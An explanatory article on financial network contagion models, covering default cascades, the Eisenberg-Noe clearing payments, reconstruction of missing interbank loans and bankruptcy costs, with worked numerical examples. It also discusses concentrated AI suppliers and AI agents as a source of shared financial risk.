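# Network contagion models and the behavior they leave out

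## What contagion models trace and what they hold fixed

A network contagion model calculates how one institution's failure spreads to others through the debts, payments or services that connect them. Central banks use such models to estimate what would happen if a particular bank could not repay its loans, and researchers have extended them to investment funds and insurers. Caccioli (2025) explains in *Understanding Financial Contagion* that the word "contagion" comes from epidemiology, since a failing bank passes losses to its lenders much as an infected person passes on a disease. A standard contagion model follows these losses but leaves out how lenders react. They ask for their money back when they hear that a bank is failing, just as people stay at home when they hear of an epidemic.

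### Balance sheets, capital and cash

A balance sheet lists an institution's assets, such as cash and the loans it has made, on one side and the sources of its funding on the other. Those sources are its liabilities, meaning deposits and other debts it must repay, and its capital, which is the owners' share. The two sides always add up to the same total, so capital equals assets minus liabilities. Capital is a form of funding that can absorb losses, not an asset, and Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in a primer for the Bank of England, warn against the common habit of saying that banks "hold" capital, as if it were kept in a vault.

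A bank can run out of capital while it has plenty of cash. Whelan (2025), in *Liquidity and Solvency*, describes a bank with €50 in cash and €100 in loans, funded by €149 of deposits and €1 of capital. If some borrowers default and the loans are worth only €98, the bank has €148 in assets and owes €149. It is insolvent, though it could still pay out €50 tomorrow.

A bank might hold €2 in cash and €148 in long mortgages, funded by €130 of deposits and €20 of capital. It is comfortably solvent but illiquid, meaning that it could not pay depositors who asked for €10 this afternoon. Illiquidity can turn into insolvency, because a bank that has to sell mortgages in a hurry will probably sell them at a loss.

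Strictly speaking, a default is a missed payment. Contagion models often use insolvency as a stand-in, as Caccioli notes. This is convenient because an analyst can determine insolvency from a balance sheet, but a model that tests only for solvency will count a solvent bank as healthy even when it misses a payment.

Contagion along links is possible because one firm's debt is another firm's asset. If bank A borrows 20 from bank B, A records a liability of 20 and B records an asset of 20. When A cannot repay, B's asset shrinks while B's own debts stay the same, so the whole loss falls on B's capital. Caccioli writes the balance sheet of a bank *i* in a form that separates these claims from everything else:

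A_i(int) + A_i(ext) = L_i(int) + L_i(ext) + E_i

Here A_i(int) is what other banks owe bank *i*, and A_i(ext) is its assets outside the banking network, such as mortgages. L_i(int) is what it owes other banks, L_i(ext) is what it owes everyone else, and E_i is its capital. Each bank's A(int) is included in other banks' L(int), which links their balance sheets. An exposure network maps the institutions and what each stands to lose if another fails to pay or perform.

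In *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, Upper (2011) examined eight developed countries and found that in five of them the median bank's claims on other banks exceeded its capital at the end of 2006. For many European banks these claims were at least five times capital, so losing a fifth of them would have wiped out such a bank's capital.

### Three ways failures come to coincide

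When several institutions fail in the same month, one failure may have led to the next, or the failures may have other explanations. The balance sheets afterwards may look much the same in either case.

Losses sometimes pass along links. A builder goes bankrupt owing a plumber for three months' work, and the plumber then misses a loan payment. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, a survey of the field, consider the insurer AIG the closest example from the 2008 crisis. AIG had sold several large banks guarantees on pools of assets that included risky mortgages, and it could not meet its obligations when those assets lost value. The US government supplied the money to pay the banks, so the chain stopped there. AIG is not a pure example, though, because in many of the pools losses never reached the level at which it had to pay out. AIG was brought down by its customers'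 demands for collateral, which grew as the guarantees looked more likely to be needed.

A common shock strikes many participants at once and does not pass from one to the next. For example, when interest rates rise, thousands of households with variable-rate mortgages may fall behind together. Something similar happened to American savings and loan institutions in the 1980s. They paid market rates on deposits but earned fixed rates on old mortgages, and many moved into risky commercial property to make up the difference. Hundreds had failed by the end of the decade, at an estimated cost of $160 billion. Glasserman and Young point out that these institutions had few if any debts to one another, so an exposure network would have shown almost no links between them.

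Failures can also coincide because people change what they do. Savers who hear that one bank is in trouble may empty their accounts at another that was sound. Savers and companies treat money-market funds much like bank accounts. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a money-market fund that held its debt had to liquidate. Investors then withdrew money from others, including some with no direct exposure to Lehman, and lenders hoarded cash. Glasserman and Young judge that those days looked more like a run than a chain of defaults.

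In August 2007, some hedge funds that traded by mathematical rules had to raise cash and sold shares. Algorithms at similar funds reacted by selling too, and the losses spread among the firms for several days even though they had no contracts with one another.

A cap on what one bank may lend another would limit the damage that spreads through interbank loans, but Upper observes that it would do little about the other channels. Real crises tend to combine all of them, and a common shock that uses up the banks' capital also makes the links between them more dangerous.

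### What a standard model fixes before it runs

Two papers published a year apart gave economists a way to calculate how losses spread along the links between firms. Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, modeled four regions whose banks keep deposits with each other as insurance against sudden withdrawals. This insurance works while the system as a whole has enough cash. In a shortage, a small shock in one region can bring down the rest, depending on the pattern of the deposits. Allen and Gale deliberately excluded other channels, including the possibility that trouble in one region serves as a warning about another. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, then showed how to calculate what each firm can pay when that depends on what the others pay it. The field was still small when the financial crisis came. Upper counted just over 15 simulation studies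 of interbank contagion by late 2009, and thought they had played no significant part in policy during the crisis. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2010 that policymakers had "felt abandoned by conventional tools", and work on financial networks grew quickly. By the time Gale (2017) published *Financial Contagion Revisited*, there were whole surveys of this work.

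Most models that apply this work to real banking systems start with the same four inputs. The analyst first chooses the participants. In the studies Upper reviewed these were banks, so none of the studies includes the money-market funds that suffered the run in 2008. The analyst then records the links between participants, meaning who owes whom, and how much, on a particular date. The third input is a payment rule, which determines what a failed institution still pays and how its creditors share it. The last is the starting shock, usually the sudden failure of a single bank.

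After that the calculation is mechanical. Upper (2007), in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, describes the simplest and most common version, which proceeds in rounds. Suppose bank A fails, and the payment rule is that every creditor of a failed bank loses 60 percent of its claim. Bank B lent A 20 and has capital of 10, so it loses 12 and fails. Bank C lent 5 to A and 10 to B, and has capital of 8. C survives A's failure, which costs it 3, but B's failure costs it another 6. Its total loss of 9 exceeds its capital, so it fails too. A chain like this, in which one institution's failure to pay causes others to fail, is called a default cascade.

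Suppose instead that C hears rumors about A a week earlier and asks B for its 10 back. If B has the cash and pays, C loses only 3 and survives. B still fails when A does, and its remaining creditors share what is left without that cash. If B does not have the cash, C's request could cause B to fail before A has missed a payment. The list of failures changes even though the debts and the shock at A are the same throughout.

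### Behavioral feedback

C's request is a small example of behavioral feedback, in which participants change their actions because of a crisis and thereby change the crisis. This feedback can alter all four things that the model holds fixed.

Of the things contagion models hold fixed, the links between institutions most obviously change in a crisis. Lenders cut credit lines, decline to renew loans that fall due, or transfer contracts to someone else. The payment rule may fail as well, because a bank that could pay may choose to keep its cash. New participants arrive, typically a government with money, as with AIG. Even the starting shock may be partly a product of reactions, so a model that starts with Lehman's failure leaves out much of the behavior that came before it. The price of insurance against a Lehman default had been rising for months before September 2008, and Upper describes how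 the firm found it harder and harder to borrow until it failed.

In the simulations, banks "sit tight" (Upper's phrase) while their counterparties weaken. Most of the models assume that contagion is instantaneous, so no one has time to react. One reasonable defense, which Caccioli notes, is that stress tests often concern short periods, over which the network hardly changes. But Upper argues that the assumption suits unexpected failures, which are rare if they happen at all.

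It is harder to say how much difference the omission makes, and two studies that Upper reviews point in different directions. Degryse and Nguyen reran their simulation of Belgian banks counting only loans with eight days or more to run, roughly as if lenders had already withdrawn the shortest ones, and the results barely changed. But that exercise ignores the effects of the withdrawals themselves. Müller simulated those effects for Switzerland by having every bank call in its loans to other banks at once. All the banks were solvent at the start. By the end, banks with almost 90 percent of the system's assets had run out of cash, while those that had become insolvent held just under 5 percent. This is an extreme case rather than a forecast, but it shows that the withdrawals can do far more damage than the losses on the loans.

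Newer models try to include some of this behavior. In *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, a Bank of England working paper, Covi and Škrinjarić (2025) let banks respond to a shock and track how the responses make its effects worse. It is still difficult to know how institutions would actually respond.

### Why AI systems raise the question again

A foundation model is a large AI model on which developers build many products. Some of these products are AI agents, which take actions such as trading or sending payments. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes such agents as perceiving their surroundings and acting on their own for a time to achieve goals that people set in advance.

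Two companies that have never done business with each other may both manage their cash with agents that run on the same foundation model. If the model fails, both companies are in trouble at once. An analyst can treat this as a common shock or add the model to the map as a shared supplier. The case in which nothing fails is harder. Both agents read the same news, draw the same conclusion and move their money out of the same bank within minutes, and then each reacts to the fall in confidence that the other helped to cause. Trading funds did something similar in August 2007 with separately written programs. Agents that share a model may change strategy together more closely than those funds did, and an exposure network has no link along which to trace this.

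### What the analyst has to deliver

A central bank or regulator that commissions a contagion analysis wants to know which institutions fail, how much is lost, and how far to trust the figures.

The list of failures depends on whether running out of cash counts as failure, and the size of the loss depends on whose losses are included. Glasserman and Young mention the number of banks that default, the capital they lose, the shortfall in payments to households and the overall contraction of credit. A crisis can be severe on one of these measures and mild on another.

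Estimates of contagion can vary widely for the same banks, depending on what the model assumes. In a simulation of German banks, Upper and Worms put the worst case at 76 percent of the banking system's assets. When they let banks offset what they owed each other, the figure dropped below 10 percent. When they instead included guarantees from the state and other banks, it was about 15 percent. Such figures are hard to check against past failures because governments rescue most of the banks whose collapse might have tested them. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 came close to causing such a failure.

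Upper concluded that the simulations can roughly indicate whether a chain of defaults is possible and help identify the banks that could start one, particularly when the same banks keep appearing however the analyst sets up the model. Upper did not think the simulations were ready for stress tests or for choosing between policies in the middle of a crisis, mainly because the simulated banks do not react.

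## Mapping the links and choosing the shock

To begin a contagion analysis, the analyst maps the participants, or nodes, and the links between them, and chooses a starting shock. The data are often incomplete, so the analyst has to estimate some of the links.

### Participants, links and the first failure

The nodes are usually banks, because supervisors already collect their balance sheets. Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, gathered data on 25 financial networks from 13 jurisdictions. The smallest has six large Canadian banks, and the largest has more than 5,700 participants in American payments. In another, each node is a country's entire financial system. Complete data are easier to get for a few large nodes, but such a map leaves out what happens inside them. An analyst who wants to know what depositors lose can add a node for everyone outside the banking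 system. Feinstein, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities*, call this node "society".

The same institutions can look closely connected or almost unconnected, depending on which dealings count as links. Anand and colleagues had several networks for the same group of about 43 Mexican institutions. About 40 percent of the possible links existed in one payments network, but only 3 percent did in one of the lending networks. Loans are the natural choice for studying who loses money in a default. Payments matter more for studying who runs short of cash, since a bank that waits for incoming money before paying others can delay a whole chain of payments in an afternoon.

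Some links involve no contract between institutions. If two funds hold the same bonds and one has to sell in a hurry, the price falls and the other fund loses money too. The analyst includes this effect, called a fire sale, by linking each fund to the assets it holds.

A technology supplier can also be a node, with a link to each institution that uses its service. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) describes hub-and-spoke networks of this shape, in which trouble at the hub reaches every spoke even if the spokes do not deal with each other. These links are hard to quantify because the price of a contract is a poor guide to what an institution stands to lose. A bank may pay €1 million a year for software it needs to process any payment at all.

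The usual shock is the failure of a single bank. The analyst can repeat the exercise for each bank, which makes the banks easy to compare, and any further failure must have come through the links. The alternative is a scenario that hits many banks at once. Feinstein and colleagues supposed that Greece had defaulted on its debt and left the euro, and set the value of every bank's Greek bonds to zero. This is more realistic, but it is partly a common shock, so the analyst has to separate the banks that fail because of their own bonds from those that fail because of other banks. If the shock is an outage at a supplier, the analyst must also choose how long it lasts.

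### Filling in missing loans

A regulator often knows how much each bank has lent to other banks in total but not to which ones. Information on individual loans is confidential, as Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reconstruction methods for networks*, and a regulator may have no legal right to data from abroad. Crises sometimes lead to better data, as in Mexico, where the central bank began collecting daily figures on who owed whom after the peso crisis of 1994.

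The standard way to fill the gaps is maximum-entropy reconstruction, which spreads each bank's known total as evenly as possible over all the other banks. The first guess for what bank *i* has lent to bank *j* is

x_ij = a_i × l_j / T

where a_i is everything *i* has lent to other banks, l_j is everything *j* has borrowed from them, and T is the total of all such loans. If *j* accounts for a tenth of all borrowing, it gets a tenth of every other bank's lending. The formula would also have banks lending to themselves, so the analyst sets those entries to zero and rescales the rest, first by lender and then by borrower, until every bank's totals are right again. *Systemic liquidity contagion in the European interbank market* (2019) defends this as the most reasonable assumption for an analyst who knows nothing else about the market. Its drawback is that nearly every bank ends up lending to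 nearly every other.

To see why this matters, suppose that each of four banks has lent 30 to the others and borrowed 30 from them. Bank A fails, and as in the earlier example, creditors of a failed bank lose 60 percent of their claims. At least three different maps fit these totals:

| Who lends to whom | Number of links | Further failures if each bank has capital of 10 | Further failures if each bank has capital of 5 |
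|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends 10 to each of the others | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| The banks form two pairs and lend 30 within each pair | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The banks form a ring and each lends 30 to the next | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With capital of 10, the even spread makes the system look safe, because each of A's creditors loses only 6. *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion* (2017) concludes that maximum entropy severely underestimates contagion for a similar reason. But with capital of 5, a loss of 6 makes all three creditors fail under the even spread, while only one fails under the paired map. Whether the method underestimates or overestimates contagion therefore depends on how much capital the banks have relative to the size of the loans.

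Real networks are often sparse, especially large ones. Anand and colleagues found that only about 3 percent of the possible links existed among nearly 600 German banks, and about 1 percent among more than 500 Italian ones. A few core banks deal with each other and pass money between the rest. But almost every possible link existed among the six Canadian banks, so the even spread may be close to the truth in small systems.

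Several methods produce sparser maps. The minimum-density method minimizes the number of links needed to match the known totals, and tends to connect large banks with small ones. It can err in the opposite direction, since a few very large loans make each failure more damaging to the lender. *Reconstructing networks* (2020) notes that maps that are too sparse overestimate systemic risk. In the example above, the pairs and the ring both have four links but give different results, so minimizing the number of links is not enough to determine the result.

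As a compromise, fitness models give each bank a score, often based on its size, and make a link more likely when both banks have high scores. The analyst then generates many possible maps instead of one. In the version that Anand and colleagues tested, the banks' totals are correct only on average over all the maps. *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) shows that in very sparse networks, below a certain density, the totals in a typical map may stray too far from the known ones for the map to be usable.

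### Which method comes closest

Anand and colleagues tested seven methods on networks whose true links were known. Because the data were confidential, they sent the same code to each participating authority. Researchers there reduced their own data to totals, ran the methods, compared the results with the real network and sent back only summary scores.

The best method depended on what the analyst wanted to get right. Among the methods that produce a single map, minimum density was best at identifying which links existed, and it did best in 17 of the 25 markets on the simplest count of errors. That measure is easy to score well on, because a method gets credit for correctly leaving links out. In the Italian network, a map with no links would be correct for almost 99 percent of pairs.

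Maximum entropy did better at reproducing loan sizes. It also came a close second when Anand and colleagues ranked banks by DebtRank, a measure of how much of other banks' interbank assets one bank's failure puts at risk. The best method on that test draws loan sizes from a statistical distribution fitted to the banks' totals and, like maximum entropy, produces dense maps. Anand and colleagues infer that DebtRank depends more on loan sizes than on the exact pattern of links.

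A reconstructed map that ranks banks correctly can help a supervisor decide which ones to watch, but it can still understate the damage each would cause. In a working paper on lending by Japanese banks to companies, Caccioli and colleagues (2018) compared levels of risk and found that the real network was in most cases riskier than any of the reconstructions. A cautious analyst would therefore trust a reconstructed map's ranking of institutions much more than its estimate of the total loss.

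### How errors in the map change the result

Feinstein and colleagues examined how such errors affect the clearing payments, the amounts banks can actually pay when each bank's payments depend on the others'. Their 2011 data on 87 European banks included each bank's total assets, capital and estimated lending to other banks, so they assumed that each bank had borrowed roughly as much from other banks as it had lent. They generated 1,000 networks that fitted these totals and simulated the Greek default in each.

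The same nine banks defaulted in all 1,000 networks. Other banks failed in only three of the networks, with one to three additional failures in each. On this evidence, which banks fail hardly depends on who owes whom.

The amounts were more sensitive. For each network, Feinstein and colleagues calculated the worst effect that errors of a fixed overall size could have if the analyst knew which links existed but not their exact sizes. The clearing payments could be off by up to about 2 percent, and the payout to society by between 0.1 and 0.7 percent, or €23.2 billion to €162.4 billion. When the analyst also did not know which links existed, the upper limit on the error in society's payout roughly doubled.

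These are worst cases, in which all the errors push in the most harmful direction, and Feinstein and colleagues extrapolated them from the effect of very small errors. Ordinary errors seem to largely cancel out. Across the 1,000 networks, the overall size of the clearing payments varied by less than €27 million out of nearly €5 trillion. However, the method started from an even chance of a link between any two banks, while large real networks have only a few percent of the possible links. The 1,000 networks may therefore resemble one another more than they resemble the real one. Feinstein and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration of their method, not a full empirical study.

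They also prove that errors in the interbank loans do not affect society's payout when no bank defaults or when all of them do. In the first case everyone gets paid in full, and in the second all the money in the system ends up with outside creditors, whichever banks it passes through. So an accurate map of these loans matters most in crises where some banks fail and others survive.

### Records of who depends on AI

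A map of loans doesn't show which technology suppliers firms use, so the analyst needs other records to add AI suppliers. The most detailed in Europe are the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have had to keep since January 2025 under an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Combined, the registers form a map with suppliers as the hubs. European supervisors use them to decide which suppliers are critical and need direct oversight. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

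Britain has a similar regime for suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains. The European Central Bank (ECB) has also asked banks to submit plans for strengthening their cyber defenses by October 31, 2026. *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the plans should cover the banks' reliance on outside software.

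Adoption surveys are broader but vaguer. *How will AI transform financial services* (Eurofi, 2025) cites official figures showing that more than 75 percent of British financial firms use AI, up from 58 percent two years earlier. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten large euro area banks use generative AI. These figures go out of date quickly. The most accessible survey that Cecchetti and colleagues could find for their December 2025 report dated from spring 2023, when most EU banks neither used AI for the listed tasks nor planned to soon. Much of the information also comes from the banks themselves. The ECB warns in *AI workshops with banks 2025* that the answers it collected are self-reported and are not a supervisory assessment.

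Surveys like these count users, but contagion depends on how many of them share a supplier. If nine in ten banks use generative AI, they might rely on a dozen different models or all on the same one.

Thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, according to a report by Cecchetti and colleagues for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. They say these providers will probably become highly connected nodes. High costs keep new competitors out, and switching providers is expensive for banks.

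They also see a problem in banks using similar models. A flaw in a model that many banks share could make them all fail at once, and this risk is "not well captured by the interbank exposure matrices" of traditional stress tests. Even without a flaw, banks with similar models may react to news in similar ways. Some of this similarity predates AI, since risk managers have long learned the same theories and bought the same software.

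The ECB returned to the subject in November 2026 with Weistroffer's (2026) *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, published in its *Financial Stability Review*. The study found that shared technology could expose banks and asset managers to the same risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026). The study also identifies a less direct link through borrowers and other companies whose businesses AI is changing.

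Both publications make a good case for adding AI suppliers to the map, but neither shows how large the links should be. Cecchetti and colleagues sort AI's features by the kinds of risk they could increase, but explicitly leave open how intense those risks would be. The ECB study warns that its surveys are not directly comparable because they define AI differently and question different groups. It calls for better data.

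### What the records leave out

Suppose one bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, and another buys a cash-management agent from a different company. Both products run on the same foundation model, but a list of the banks' direct suppliers would not show this link. In the DORA registers, firms must also list important subcontractors for services that support critical functions. But a bank may not know every company its supplier relies on, and less important services can be exempt. Cecchetti and colleagues describe exposures to "clients of clients of clients" that probably no one observes in full.

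Even when two banks correctly list the same developer, they may use different versions of its model. A fault in the newest version would then affect only one of them. The developer may also replace the model under the same contract, which changes the bank's system but not its entry in the register.

An analyst also learns little from a supplier's name about what the AI is allowed to do. A bank might use the same model to draft emails and to move deposits. Moving deposits matters far more for a contagion analysis, because it can change the links between institutions during a crisis. The Brussels Times reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said most current uses have limited autonomy, though agents are starting to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. The analyst would need to know which agents can act without a person's approval, and up to what amount.

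Fallback arrangements are just as hard to determine from these records. DORA registers record whether a firm has a plan for leaving an important supplier, but a plan to switch over several months is little help in an outage of a few hours. The replacement may run on the same foundation model as the original, or fifty banks may have chosen the same backup supplier, which could serve any one of them but not all fifty at once.

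## Calculating who can pay after a default

Once the map and the shock are ready, the analyst calculates how much each bank can still pay. The earlier examples used a fixed loss of 60 percent for creditors of a failed bank. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, creditors' losses depend instead on what the failed banks still have. That makes the calculation circular. If A owes money to B, B to C and C to A, then what A can pay depends on what C pays, which depends on what B pays, which depends on what A pays.

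### Three rules for repayment

*On Optimal Clearing Payments in Financial Networks* (Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov, 2021) sets out the model's three rules. Under limited liability, a bank cannot pay out more than it has. Debt has priority over equity, so the owners keep nothing until the bank has paid its creditors in full. Creditors share in proportion to their claims, as bankruptcy laws around the world generally require. If a bank has 70 and owes 100, each creditor gets 70 percent of its claim.

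It follows that each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

p_i = min( L_i , A_i(ext) + Σ_j s_ji × p_j )

Here p_i is the total that bank *i* pays, L_i is everything it owes, and A_i(ext) is its outside assets, as before. s_ji is the share of bank *j*'s debts that it owes to bank *i*, so the sum is what *i* receives from other banks. Payments that satisfy this equation for every bank at once are called clearing payments.

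### An example with three banks

Suppose three banks owe each other money in a ring, and each also owes money to outsiders such as depositors:

| Bank | Owes to another bank | Owes to outsiders | Outside assets | Claim on another bank | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 to B | 40 | 90 | 20 on C | 10 |
| B | 50 to C | 50 | 50 | 60 on A | 10 |
| C | 20 to A | 80 | 60 | 50 on B | 10 |

Each bank has 110 in assets and owes 100. A then loses 40 on its mortgages, which leaves it with outside assets of 50.

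Eisenberg and Noe devised the "fictitious default" algorithm to find the clearing payments. It first assumes that every bank pays in full, then checks whether each one could. B and C could, but A could not, because it has only 50 plus the 20 from C.

In the next round, the analyst still assumes B and C pay in full and calculates that A pays 70. B receives 60 percent of that, or 42. With its outside assets, B now has 92, so it defaults too.

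The analyst then assumes that only C pays in full and solves for A and B together. A still pays 70 and B pays 92. C receives 46 from B instead of 50, so it has 106, which covers its debts of 100 and leaves capital of 6. There are no new defaults, so the calculation stops. The clearing payments are 70 for A, 92 for B and 100 for C.

Each round except the last adds at least one default, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of banks. Without the algorithm, an analyst might have to test every combination of defaulting banks. That would be manageable for three banks, but the 87 European banks in Feinstein and colleagues' study have about 150 trillion trillion combinations.

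The round in which a bank fails also helps show whether its failure depends on other banks. A fails even if everyone else pays, while B fails only because A does. In a 1999 draft of their paper, Eisenberg and Noe suggest running the algorithm on many random shocks and recording how often each bank fails in each round, as a measure of its exposure to the others. The defaults are called "fictitious" because the rounds are steps in a calculation and need not match the order in which banks would fail in a real crisis.

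Another method is to find the largest total payments the banks can make without any bank paying more than it has or owes. According to the 1999 draft, Kuwait's monetary authorities did this to settle debts after the al-Manakh stock market crashed. The result is the same even if the analyst gives some banks' payments more weight than others, because the clearing payments are as large as possible for every bank at once.

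### Why a solution exists and when it is unique

An analyst can always find clearing payments by assuming that every bank pays in full, then repeatedly recalculating what each can pay. A bank that receives less never pays more, so each recalculation leaves every payment the same or lower. Payments cannot fall below zero, so they must eventually settle. Eisenberg and Noe proved that clearing payments always exist using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some set of payments stays the same when recalculated. Ghrist, Gould and colleagues (2025) stress in *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* that the proof requires only that a bank never pays out less when it receives more.

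The example also has only one solution. If there were another in which C paid 1 less, A would receive 0.2 less, and its payments would fall by at most 0.2. B would then receive at most 0.12 less, and C at most 0.06 less. Losing 0.06 can't make C pay 1 less, so the second solution cannot exist. The difference shrinks around the ring because part of every payment goes to outsiders.

The argument fails for two banks that owe each other 10 and have no other assets or debts. Both could pay 10, both could pay 5, or both could pay nothing, and the rules would hold each time. Calafiore and colleagues prove that closed groups like this, with no money coming in from elsewhere and none going out, are the only exception. Stachurski (2022), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria*, removes the exception with a convention that all payments are zero if nobody in the group has any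 cash to begin with, since no one can make the first payment.

Real banks are unlikely to form such a group. Banerjee, Bernstein and Feinstein (2018) note in *Dynamic clearing and contagion in financial networks* that the solution is unique if every bank owes something to outsiders, and almost any bank with depositors does.

### Where the losses go

The owners of the three banks lose 24 in total, because A and B lose all their capital and C loses 4. A pays 70 percent of its debts, so its outside creditors lose 12 of their 40. B pays 92 percent, so its outside creditors lose 4 of their 50. Together, the owners and outside creditors lose 40, the same amount A lost on its mortgages.

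This holds for any network and any shock in the basic model. A payment from one bank to another reduces what the first bank has and increases what the second has by the same amount, so it cancels out when the analyst adds up the system. What is left is

capital left to owners + payments to outsiders = outside assets

Before the shock, the owners' 30 and the outsiders' 170 add up to 200. Afterwards, the owners' 6 and the outsiders' 154 add up to 160. In the basic model, interbank debts therefore determine who bears the loss without changing its total size.

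Adding up the fall in each bank's assets counts some losses twice. The three banks' total assets fall by 62, from 330 to 268, but 22 of that is money that B failed to receive from A and C failed to receive from B, and it reappears in the losses of B's and C's owners and creditors. The fall in total assets is a valid measure of how much the banks' balance sheets shrink, but not of how much poorer people are. Eisenberg and Noe use a measure of this kind when they conclude that shocks lower the total value of the system even if no resources are wasted.

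A fixed loss rate creates losses. If creditors of a failed bank always lost 60 percent, all three banks would fail, and the total loss would be 132. Each bank would pay out only 40 even though it had considerably more. The rule can make sense if creditors must wait years for the rest, or if bankruptcy uses up much of a bank's value, but an analyst should say which of these it represents.

### Adding bankruptcy costs

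A failed bank has to pay lawyers and administrators, and it may have to sell or call in loans early for less than they are worth. Glasserman and Young point out that the original model omits these bankruptcy costs, which can greatly amplify a default. Rogers and Veraart (2013) added them in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*.

Suppose a defaulting bank keeps only 90 percent of its assets. A has 70 after the shock and now pays 63. B's share of that is 37.8, so B has 87.8 and pays 79.0. C receives 39.5 from B, which brings it to 99.5. It owes 100, so it also defaults.

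C's default reduces what A receives, which reduces what B and then C receive, so the analyst has to solve three equations together:

p_A = 0.9 × (50 + 0.2 × p_C)

p_B = 0.9 × (50 + 0.6 × p_A)

p_C = 0.9 × (60 + 0.5 × p_B)

The payments are about 61.0, 78.0 and 89.1. The owners lose all 30 of their capital, and outsiders lose about 35, more than twice as much as before. Total losses reach about 65, of which 40 is the original loss and 25 is the cost of the three bankruptcies.

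C matters most here. It was short by less than half a unit, but it pays about 11 less than it owes because the default costs apply to all of its assets as soon as it defaults. When a bank is this close to the default threshold, a small error in the data can change the estimated loss by many times the size of the error.

### Why several solutions can now exist

The same jump in payments can make a default self-fulfilling. Suppose that defaulting banks keep only 80 percent of their assets, and that A loses 8 instead of 40, which its capital of 10 can absorb. If C pays in full, A has 102 and pays in full, and so do B and C, so the total loss is 8.

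But suppose C pays only 79. A then receives 15.8 instead of 20 and has 97.8, so it defaults and pays 78.2. This leaves B with 96.9, so B defaults and pays 77.6. C receives 38.8 and has 98.8, so it defaults and pays 79.0, as supposed. Every bank has again followed the rules, but all three have failed and the total loss is about 67.

The proof of uniqueness no longer works because a bank that receives slightly less can now pay much less. Eisenberg and Noe wrote in their 1999 draft that substantial fixed costs of distress could leave a network without a unique solution. A solution still exists, because a bank that receives more never pays less.

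Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks*, find that if a bank's bankruptcy costs depend only on itself and on banks it is linked to through debts, several solutions can exist only if there is a cycle of debts, such as A owing B, B owing C, and C owing A. If C owed A nothing, the analyst could calculate A's payments, then B's, then C's, and there would be only one solution.

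Bankruptcy costs can also create a loop between banks with no chain of debts between them. This happens if one bank's failure raises the cost of another bank's failure, for example through a fire sale.

Jackson and Pernoud also show that lower default costs make self-fulfilling defaults possible in fewer situations. In the example, when defaulting banks keep 80 percent of their assets, there are two solutions if A's loss is between about 6 and 10. When they keep 90 percent, there are two solutions only if the loss is between about 36 and 38. A and B default in both of these, and C defaults in only one.

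An analyst who runs the usual method, the fictitious default algorithm, will not notice the second solution. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) notes that the algorithm finds the greatest solution, in which every bank pays at least as much as in any other. Rogers and Veraart describe the same result as letting banks fail one after another until only solvent ones remain. The greatest solution is the best case, and a cautious analyst would also calculate the worst case by assuming that every bank has defaulted and then checking whether any of them could pay in full.

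A regulator would benefit from knowing about a large gap between the two cases, because closing it may be cheap. When A has lost 8, a credible guarantee of C's debt of 20 to A would rule out the bad outcome. A could then pay in full whatever C did, so B and C could too, and nobody would have to call on the guarantee.

### Changing who comes first

The proportional rule affects the results as much as the costs do. *Decentralized Payment Clearing using Blockchain and Optimal Bidding* (2021) calls it a crucial assumption but notes that other bankruptcy rules could replace it. The table compares three rules using A's earlier loss of 40, and the last column adds bankruptcy costs of 10 percent.

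| Who comes first | Banks that default | Owners' loss | Outsiders' loss | Total loss | Total loss with bankruptcy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (proportional sharing) | A and B | 24 | 16 | 40 | 65 |
| Other banks | A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 47 |
| Outsiders | A, B and C | 30 | 10 | 40 | 57 |

If A pays B first, it can pay the full 60, and the chain of defaults stops there, but A's outside creditors get only 10 of the 40 it owes them. If every bank pays outsiders first, outsiders lose less than under any other rule, but all three banks fail. A regulator who wants as few defaults as possible would therefore choose the opposite rule from one who wants to protect depositors.

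Calafiore and colleagues argue that a system could reduce its total loss by giving up proportional sharing, and support this with simulations of artificial networks. They measure the loss as the gap between what banks owe and what they pay. In the example, this gap is 38 under proportional sharing and 30 if banks are paid first, but the people involved lose 40 either way.

When defaults carry bankruptcy costs, avoiding one reduces the total loss, but the savings may go to the wrong people. If banks are paid first, the total loss is about 18 lower than under proportional sharing. The owners of B and C get all the benefit, while outsiders as a group lose 37 instead of 35.

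### What the model assumes about conduct

The model assumes that banks follow the legal rules on who gets paid what, so every bank pays as much as it can, even one that knows it is about to fail. Ghrist and colleagues list the absence of strategic behavior among the model's limitations.

In the model, the banks also pay at the same moment. *Decentralized Payment Clearing using Blockchain and Optimal Bidding* cites a proof that many small payments between individual banks lead to nearly the same result as one central settlement, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. But when debts fall due on different dates, rearranging those dates can change which banks default, as Banerjee and colleagues show.

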